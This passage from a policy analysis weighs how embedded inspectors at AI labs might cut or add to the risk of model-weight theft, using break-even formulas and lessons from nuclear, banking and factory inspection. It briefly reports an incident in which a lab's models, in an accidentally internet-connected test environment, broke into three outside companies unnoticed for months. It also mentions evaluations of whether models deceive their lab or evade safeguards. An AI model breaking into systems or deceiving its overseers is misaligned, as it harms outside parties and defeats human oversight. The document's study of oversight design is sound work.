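In the 1990s, an earlier version of these exercises revealed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested, even though operators knew the date in advance. In 2003 GAO reported that plants had sometimes added guards or barriers for the exercise, so their everyday defences may have been weaker than the results suggested.

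Mitch and colleagues note that the commission can back up its findings by changing, suspending or revoking a plant's licence. But in 2004 the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the plants, to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut would therefore sometimes be testing its own guards, a conflict of interest much like that of Gujarat's auditors.

The exercises show whether guards can stop a particular team on a particular night, but they can't show that real attacks have become less successful, because no armed group is known to have stormed an American nuclear power plant.

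An AI lab could run a similar test more cheaply. A team could start with an ordinary inspector's account and, without the security staff knowing the date, try to smuggle out a harmless file as large as the model's weights. If the file got out, the lab would learn more than it could from a list of completed security tasks.

### How much of this applies to weight theft?

The workplace and banking studies are good evidence that outsiders can change how a company behaves. If a lab has left a known weakness unfixed because fixing it would slow research, an inspector could plausibly get the lab to fix it. The studies are much weaker evidence of how much the fix would reduce theft.

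A study of 818 firms could detect a 9% change in injuries because injuries are common. Thefts of frontier weights are far too rare for researchers to detect a change that small. Suppose inspectors halved each lab's annual chance of theft from 5% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 combined years of data from labs with inspectors and another 900 from labs without. Collecting that much data from six labs would take 300 years, assuming every theft is discovered.

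A thief also responds to what inspectors do, and will look for another route if one is closed. In a factory, repairing one dangerous machine doesn't make the others more dangerous. Suppose a lab has ten weaknesses, and a determined thief tries them all, with an independent 20% chance of success at each. The thief's overall chance of success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The table shows how that chance falls as the lab fixes the weaknesses, and compares this with the fall in injuries as a factory repairs ten machines that each cause a tenth of them.

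| Number fixed | Thief's chance of success | Fall in theft risk | Fall in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | None | None |
| 1 | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 20% | 78% | 90% |

The first few repairs do little against this thief, and the last few do the most. An inspector who finds one fault a year may therefore have almost no effect on theft at a badly protected lab, but could be very useful at one that is nearly secure. A thief with less time or money would try fewer routes, so each repair would help more. Some thieves might also attack another lab instead, which helps the inspected lab but not the public if the other lab's model is just as dangerous.

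For these reasons, the 9.4% from California shouldn't be used as an estimate of how much inspectors would reduce weight theft. Its closeness to the 8% reduction calculated earlier for a security inspector with legal authority is a coincidence, since that figure came from guesses about a different process.

The inspectors in these studies also did little harm that would offset the benefits of inspection. An estimate for an AI lab would have to account for such harm, because an inspector there can steal or give a thief a way in.

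Mitch and colleagues suggest that having few labs could allow an approach more tailored to each firm, whereas the health regulator oversees more than a million organisations. Six people inside one company can examine it far more closely than a safety inspector can examine a factory on a visit.

### What the successful schemes had in common

Some features recur across these cases, but the cases differ in too many ways to prove which features made inspection work. Only the Gujarat experiment deliberately changed how inspectors were chosen, paid and checked, and it changed all three together.

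In each of these cases, someone had the power to act on what inspectors found. California's agency could fine firms, Gujarat's regulator could close factories, and the supervisors sent to Dallas could seek to have managers replaced. They didn't need to use these powers constantly. Mitch and colleagues found that security regulators mainly penalise serious or repeated violations, and often start by requiring a firm to produce a repair plan with a timetable. The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress made it possible to penalise those that refused.

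The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had far more authority than any evaluator now working at an AI lab, but their case shows that authority isn't enough if inspectors hesitate to use it. If each serious finding had a fixed deadline, and a missed deadline were automatically reported to someone more senior, enforcement would depend less on an examiner's patience or career worries.

The inspected firms also had little control over who inspected them or what the inspectors earned. This was true of the government inspectors in California and the bank supervisors, and it was the main change in Gujarat. A lab that pays for an evaluation through an independent fund, with someone else choosing the evaluator, would come closer to this than one that hires its own auditor. The lab could still reject an evaluator who posed a security risk, as long as someone else picked the replacement.

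Finally, the better schemes checked the facts again instead of accepting a report. Gujarat's engineers returned to the same chimneys to check them again, and the nuclear commission uses mock attackers to test whether a plant's defences can stop an attack. The equivalent at a lab would be to attack a repaired system again, ideally with people who didn't find the original fault and have no stake in the repair passing.

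## Which staffing, access and vetting raise or lower the overall risk?

Inspectors make weight theft less likely if they remove more risk than they add. A simple formula can show which choices affect that balance most.

### The break-even condition

Let b be the fraction by which inspectors cut the theft risk that the lab had before they came. Inspectors also add risk in two ways. As extra insiders, they raise the original risk by skm/N, where s is insiders' share of the risk, k is the number of inspectors, m is the relative risk of each, and N is the number of people with weight-relevant access. The organisation they work for adds more through its own computers. Call this second addition g, also as a fraction of the original risk. Overall risk falls when:

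**b > skm/N + g**

The right-hand side is the break-even reduction, the smallest cut in theft risk that inspectors must bring about to offset the risk they add.

The theft of one inspector's password already counts towards m, so g covers a break-in at headquarters, like the one at the OCC, the bank regulator. A g of 1% means that the organisation's files or systems make one extra theft possible for every hundred that would have happened anyway.

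The table gives three illustrations, none of which describes a real lab. In each, insiders account for half the risk.

| Illustration | k | m | N | g | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six inspectors without weight access | 6 | 0.1 | 500 | 0 | 0.06% |
| Twenty with employee-level access | 20 | 1 | 500 | 1% | 3% |
| Twenty with weight access, at a lab that has cut such access to 50 people | 20 | 3 | 50 | 5% | 65% |

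The six inspectors in the first case need to cut theft risk only very slightly. On the rough guesses made earlier, even an evaluator who studies only alignment might cut it by 0.35%, nearly six times the required amount. The second case requires a 3% cut. The alignment evaluator would fall well short of that, an evaluator whose remit included security would barely meet it with a guessed 3.5%, and a security inspector with legal authority would meet it comfortably with a guessed 8%. None of the three comes close to the cut required in the third case.

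The third figure is somewhat too high, because the condition assumes that inspectors' repairs do nothing to stop a dishonest inspector. A strict limit on outgoing data, for example, would stop inspectors as well as staff. If x is the right-hand side of the condition and repairs cut both the original and the added risk by the fraction b, the lab ends up with (1 − b)(1 + x) times its original risk. The break-even reduction is then x/(1 + x). This lowers the required reduction in the third case from 65% to 39%, which is still far from achievable, and hardly changes the other two.

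### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from the second illustration, where the break-even reduction is 3%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Favourable value | Break-even | Unfavourable value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' share of the risk (s) | 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 4.2% |
| Number of inspectors (k) | 6 | 1.6% | 40 | 5% |
| Relative risk of each (m) | 0.05 | 1.1% | 5 | 11% |
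| People with weight-relevant access (N) | 2,000 | 1.5% | 50 | 21% |
| The organisation's own systems (g) | 0 | 2% | 10% | 12% |

N has the largest effect, but a lab shouldn't give more staff access to the weights just to make its inspectors look safer, because the extra staff would also add risk. Among the inputs an inspection's designers can control, m and g matter more than headcount. Increasing the team from 20 to 40 raises the break-even reduction by two percentage points, while raising m to 5 raises it by eight.

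The worst choice, omitted from the table because it is so extreme, is for the inspectors' organisation to hold its own copy of the weights. If it is as likely to lose them as the lab is, total risk nearly doubles and g is about 95%. No plausible benefit from inspection would offset that increase.

Vetting lowers m, but it probably reduces skm/N by less than restricting access does. For the twenty inspectors, the screening in the earlier example would reduce skm/N from 2% to 1.7%, or to 1% on the more optimistic assumption. Giving them a tenth of the access would reduce it to 0.2%. Vetting is therefore most useful for the few inspectors whose work requires deep access. Vetting matters more if a foreign service looks for the easiest person to recruit, because one weak candidate can then compromise an otherwise careful team.

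The benefit, b, is at least as uncertain as any of the risks, since guesses for it range from 0.35% to 8%. There may be an easy way to raise b. Brundage and colleagues say that whoever leads an audit of a lab should see the results of any security tests the lab buys separately. An evaluator who read the latest results could ask which faults the lab had fixed, without needing access to the weights. But one more person would then know about the unfixed faults.

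### Weak labs and strong labs

The same inspectors can help a badly protected lab and harm a well protected one. Suppose the weak lab has a 10% chance of theft each year, half of it from 500 insiders, so that each insider accounts for 0.01 percentage points. The strong lab has cut weight access to 50 people and the risk from outside attack by 90%. Its total risk is 1% a year, half of it still from insiders.

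Twenty inspectors with weight access and an m of 3 add 0.6 points at either lab, and their organisation's systems add another 0.05. If they remove 8% of the risk they find, the results are:

| Lab and inspectors | Risk before | Points removed | Points added | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak lab, m = 3 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 9.85% |
| Strong lab, m = 3 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.65 | 1.57% |
| Strong lab, m = 0.1 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99% |

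At the strong lab, inspectors with weight access become a larger source of risk than all 50 insiders on the staff, and they have much less risk to remove. Taking away their weight access, as in the last row, eliminates most of the risk they add. The rest comes mainly from their organisation's files, and the lab could reduce it by having inspectors keep their notes on the lab's premises.

A lab could therefore tighten inspectors' access as it tightens its own staff's. A simple rule would be to hold km/N constant. If the lab cuts N from 500 to 50, twenty inspectors with full access (an m of 1) would become two with full access, or twenty with an m of 0.1. Writing this rule into the agreement would make a later restriction look less like obstruction. The agreement should also require the lab to restrict its own staff first, so that managers couldn't use security as an excuse to keep only the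 inspectors out.

The benefit of inspectors depends on how many weaknesses a lab has and how many get fixed, so assuming that they remove 8% at both labs is too simple. The thief in the earlier example has a 20% chance of success at each weakness. At a lab with ten weaknesses, five repairs cut the thief's overall chance of success by 22 percentage points, but one repair cuts it by less than three. At a lab with only two weaknesses left, one repair cuts it by 16 points, from 36% to 20%. However, the last weaknesses are likely to be the hardest to find. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of finding and fixing one of them, the average reduction would be only four points. So inspectors help a weak lab most when they can get many faults fixed. A strong lab might still benefit from admitting one exceptional specialist.

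Restricting access can also defeat the main purpose of an evaluation. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed their four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may now be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the company's safeguards would detect it. The break-even condition leaves out that loss because it covers only weight theft. A lab might sensibly accept a slightly higher risk of theft to find out whether its model is deceiving it. Inspectors who check only the lab's protection against theft rarely need such deep access to the model, so the conflict between access and security is much smaller for them.

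### How many inspectors are enough?

Two inspectors who examine the same network will find many of the same faults, so the second usually achieves less than the first. But the second has a password too, and adds about as much risk. Suppose that even a very large team could remove at most 10% of the theft risk, and that each inspector has an independent 30% chance of spotting any given fault. Then k inspectors remove:

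**b = 10% × (1 − 0.7^k)**

The next table subtracts the risk that the inspectors add, leaving out g. If m is 1 and insiders account for half the risk, each inspector raises the total risk by 0.1% at a lab where 500 people have weight-relevant access and by 1% at a lab where 50 do.

| Inspectors | Theft risk removed | Net reduction if N = 500 | Net reduction if N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
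| 4 | 7.6% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 8.7% | −0.3% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 8.0% | −10.0% |

Risk is lowest with ten inspectors at the first lab and four at the second. Beyond that, each additional inspector adds more risk than they remove. At the second lab, a team of twenty finds nearly every fault that inspectors could find, but still leaves the lab about 10% more likely to lose its weights.

The benefits of adding inspectors would level off more slowly if the inspectors had different skills, because an expert on chips and an expert on bribery are unlikely to find the same faults. The study of large American banks also found that extra attention helped firms that already had supervisors. A lab could get much of this benefit by letting more people read documents and interview staff, while giving only two or three access to the models.

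### Comparing four designs

The next table compares ways of organising inspection, using the same condition, for a lab where 500 people have weight-relevant access and insiders account for half the risk. The estimates of b follow the earlier guesses, and the other inputs are guesses too, so the order of the designs is more informative than the exact figures.

| Design | Inspectors add | Their organisation adds (g) | Inspectors remove (b) | Net effect on theft risk |
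|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty cleared government inspectors (m = 0.5) | 1% | 2% | 8% | Falls 5% |
| Six private evaluators with today's remit (m = 0.3) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.35% | Rises 0.3% |
| Four private security specialists (m = 0.5) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 3.5% | Falls 2.8% |
| Ten visitors for eight weeks a year (m = 1) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | Falls 1.3% |

**Cleared government inspectors** do best here because they can order a repair. They might also bring warnings from intelligence agencies, which the table leaves out. Their weak point is that hostile intelligence services would want their agency's files. If g were 7% instead of 2%, the advantage would disappear. The result also depends on hiring skilled people. If they had a 25% chance of finding a fault instead of 50%, b would drop to about 4% and the net gain to 1%, which is less than four good private specialists would achieve.

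**Private evaluators with today's remit** barely change the overall risk. Whether they raise or lower it depends on how well their organisation protects its files. They would lower it if g were below about 0.17%. They are at the labs mainly to judge whether models are safe, so a tiny rise in theft risk may be acceptable, but nobody should count their presence as a security measure.

**A small security-only team** would need account lists, settings and access logs, but little knowledge of how the lab trains its models. Finding the right people could be difficult. According to Brundage and colleagues, ordinary security audits are well established and some leading labs already buy them, but tests of how labs protect model weights are far less developed. The four specialists would learn where the defences are weakest, so each would need unusually careful vetting.

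**Periodic visits** reduce the time that inspectors' accounts are open. Ten people for eight weeks add about as much risk as one and a half people all year. Visitors are less likely to be there when the lab finishes a repair, which is why b is only 2%. Giving them legal authority to demand repairs would raise b to about 3.6%. Visits would suit the schedule that Brundage and colleagues suggest, which is to examine a company's overall security in depth once or twice a year, because it changes fairly slowly, and to monitor faster-changing settings automatically.

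Inspectors who only visit can miss what happens between visits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, describe an incident at Anthropic in which a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet and Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. Nobody noticed until months later, when Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A resident inspector might have spotted the connection sooner, but an inspector with access similar to the contractor's could make such a mistake just as easily.

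The designs could be combined. If the four security specialists had the government's authority, raising b to 8%, and sent the government their findings, raising g to 2%, theft risk would fall by 5.8%, slightly more than with twenty government inspectors. This assumes that four people can examine as much as twenty, which is doubtful at a large lab but more plausible if they look only at the systems that hold the weights.

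### Leicht's case for private evaluators

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to secure permanent access to the labs for private evaluators and to have those evaluators investigate incidents. A few evaluators would follow each company's Slack, look through its logs and ask to speak to executives, and they could contact federal agencies directly.

Leicht's main reason is that the government lacks the talent to do this itself. The National Security Agency can test models to some extent, and the Commerce Department has a capable testing centre, CAISI, but departmental politics have weakened it. Private evaluators are at the forefront of their field and can hire quickly. This argument is strong for judging a model's behaviour but weaker for preventing theft, because American intelligence agencies surely know more than METR does about how foreign services recruit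 people and break into networks.

Leicht also points out that several parts of the government are competing to control AI policy. If one department builds a team of inspectors and another wins control, the team's expertise may go to waste. Private evaluators could work for whichever department wins. That also has a small security benefit, because the government wouldn't need to give new people access to the labs' secrets each time responsibility moved.

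Leicht thinks that if government experts joined a lab's Slack channel, the conversation there would stop. A security inspector would then lose valuable information, since engineers often know which rules their colleagues ignore. Evaluators already know many of the people they would be watching, which might keep those people talking but may also make the evaluators reluctant to embarrass their hosts.

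Leicht considers embedding inspectors necessary but too intrusive for the government to do directly, and doesn't want the United States to copy the Chinese Communist Party's practice of placing officials in private companies. Using private evaluators would put some distance between officials and the labs. It might also make it harder for an intelligence agency to use inspections for spying, as happened in Iraq, but only to a limited extent, because the evaluators would still have to answer the government's questions.

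Under this plan, evaluators would have little authority of their own. If they found a serious fault, they would tell an official, who would decide whether to act. Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. Until it does, the White House would phone a lab's chief executive, and Leicht expects the labs to comply because they don't want to fight the administration. Leicht calls this arrangement "an objectionable state of affairs" but sees no better option. For security, it would be a real improvement on an evaluator who can only write a report. But it would work only if someone in the White House cared about problems like an unpatched server, and the White House might never call a lab on good terms with the president.

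Leicht admits that the labs may capture their evaluators. Leicht thinks the danger is greater now because labs can choose whether to be evaluated, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be tougher. Rotating evaluators and having more organisations do the work would also help, but the government would still need some experts to watch the evaluators. Leicht calls this an open problem.

Under the plan, evaluators would need better vetting before they received deep access. Leicht suggests that they sign agreements with government departments and cooperate more closely on security. Some could later become federally funded research centres, which are private organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. The government could then sponsor clearances for their staff. But if the work were restricted to US citizens, evaluators would lose some of the talent that makes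 them attractive and become more like the government inspectors they were supposed to replace.

### Who should choose and pay the checkers?

Several recent proposals would have labs choose and pay their own private evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the most popular model, in which a government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to certify that developers meet them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Connecticut has passed a law that sets up a pilot with up to five of them.

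Supporters think that private checkers understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition will keep the checkers' standards up to date. Freedman and Hadfield compare the checkers to auditors of public companies' accounts, and expect the bill to create a market that draws safety experts out of the labs, where most of them work today. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, and Hadfield helped to develop the idea.

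AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers. A certifier that demands expensive repairs could lose the contract to one that doesn't, so competition might reward leniency. Factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, and false reports became much rarer after researchers removed that choice and made other changes.

Licensing removes the worst checkers, but a company can still pick the most lenient of those who remain. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises a proposal by OpenAI on similar grounds. OpenAI would let each developer retain its own auditor instead of a government-licensed evaluator bound by rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Fathom considers this the weakest of the three proposals it compares. Fathom's preferred system has stronger rules, but it would not fully answer AI Frontiers'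 objection if developers still chose which licensed evaluator to hire.

Refusing payment, as METR does, doesn't make an evaluator independent. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access, even if no money is involved. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are also small, which makes them more likely to depend on the companies they assess. In other professions, a common warning sign is an auditor getting more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client. An evaluator whose only clients were six frontier labs paying equal fees would get almost 17% from each.

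Leniency reduces the benefit of an inspection but not its risk. If evaluators whose remit includes security press the lab to fix only half the faults they would otherwise have pursued, their b falls from 3.5% to about 1.75%. The four specialists in the table would still do more good than harm, but the twenty inspectors with employee-level access would fall well short of the 3% they need.

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would check their safety and lose money if it was too lenient. The Institute for Law and AI uses the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more than the homeowner does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several labs might pay for defences they could all use.

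Relying on insurers would probably work less well for weight theft than for accidents. An insurer cares only about losses it has to cover, and nobody may be able to trace the harm from a stolen model back to the lab that lost it. Insurers also often exclude some state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. If they did so here, they would have little financial reason to check whether a lab could resist a foreign intelligence service. An insurer that did check would hold another file on the lab's weaknesses, which would raise g.

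Another option is a levy, in which every lab pays into a fund and an independent body chooses the evaluators. Bank regulators already get much of their money from the banks they supervise, but a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes an examiner. Brundage and colleagues list industry levies among several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on which works best. They loosely estimate that the most thorough kinds of audit would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, six labs would pay $30 million a year, far less than Anthropic alone expects to spend on embedded evaluation. Cost is therefore not a good reason to let labs choose their own evaluators.

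Assigning evaluators from outside creates one security problem. If the independent body sends a different organisation to a lab every year, five organisations will know the lab's secrets after five years. If each keeps its files, and each set adds 0.5% to the theft risk, g will grow to 2.5%. The lab can avoid most of this added risk by storing the files itself, under a lock it can't open alone, and letting each new team read the previous team's notes there.
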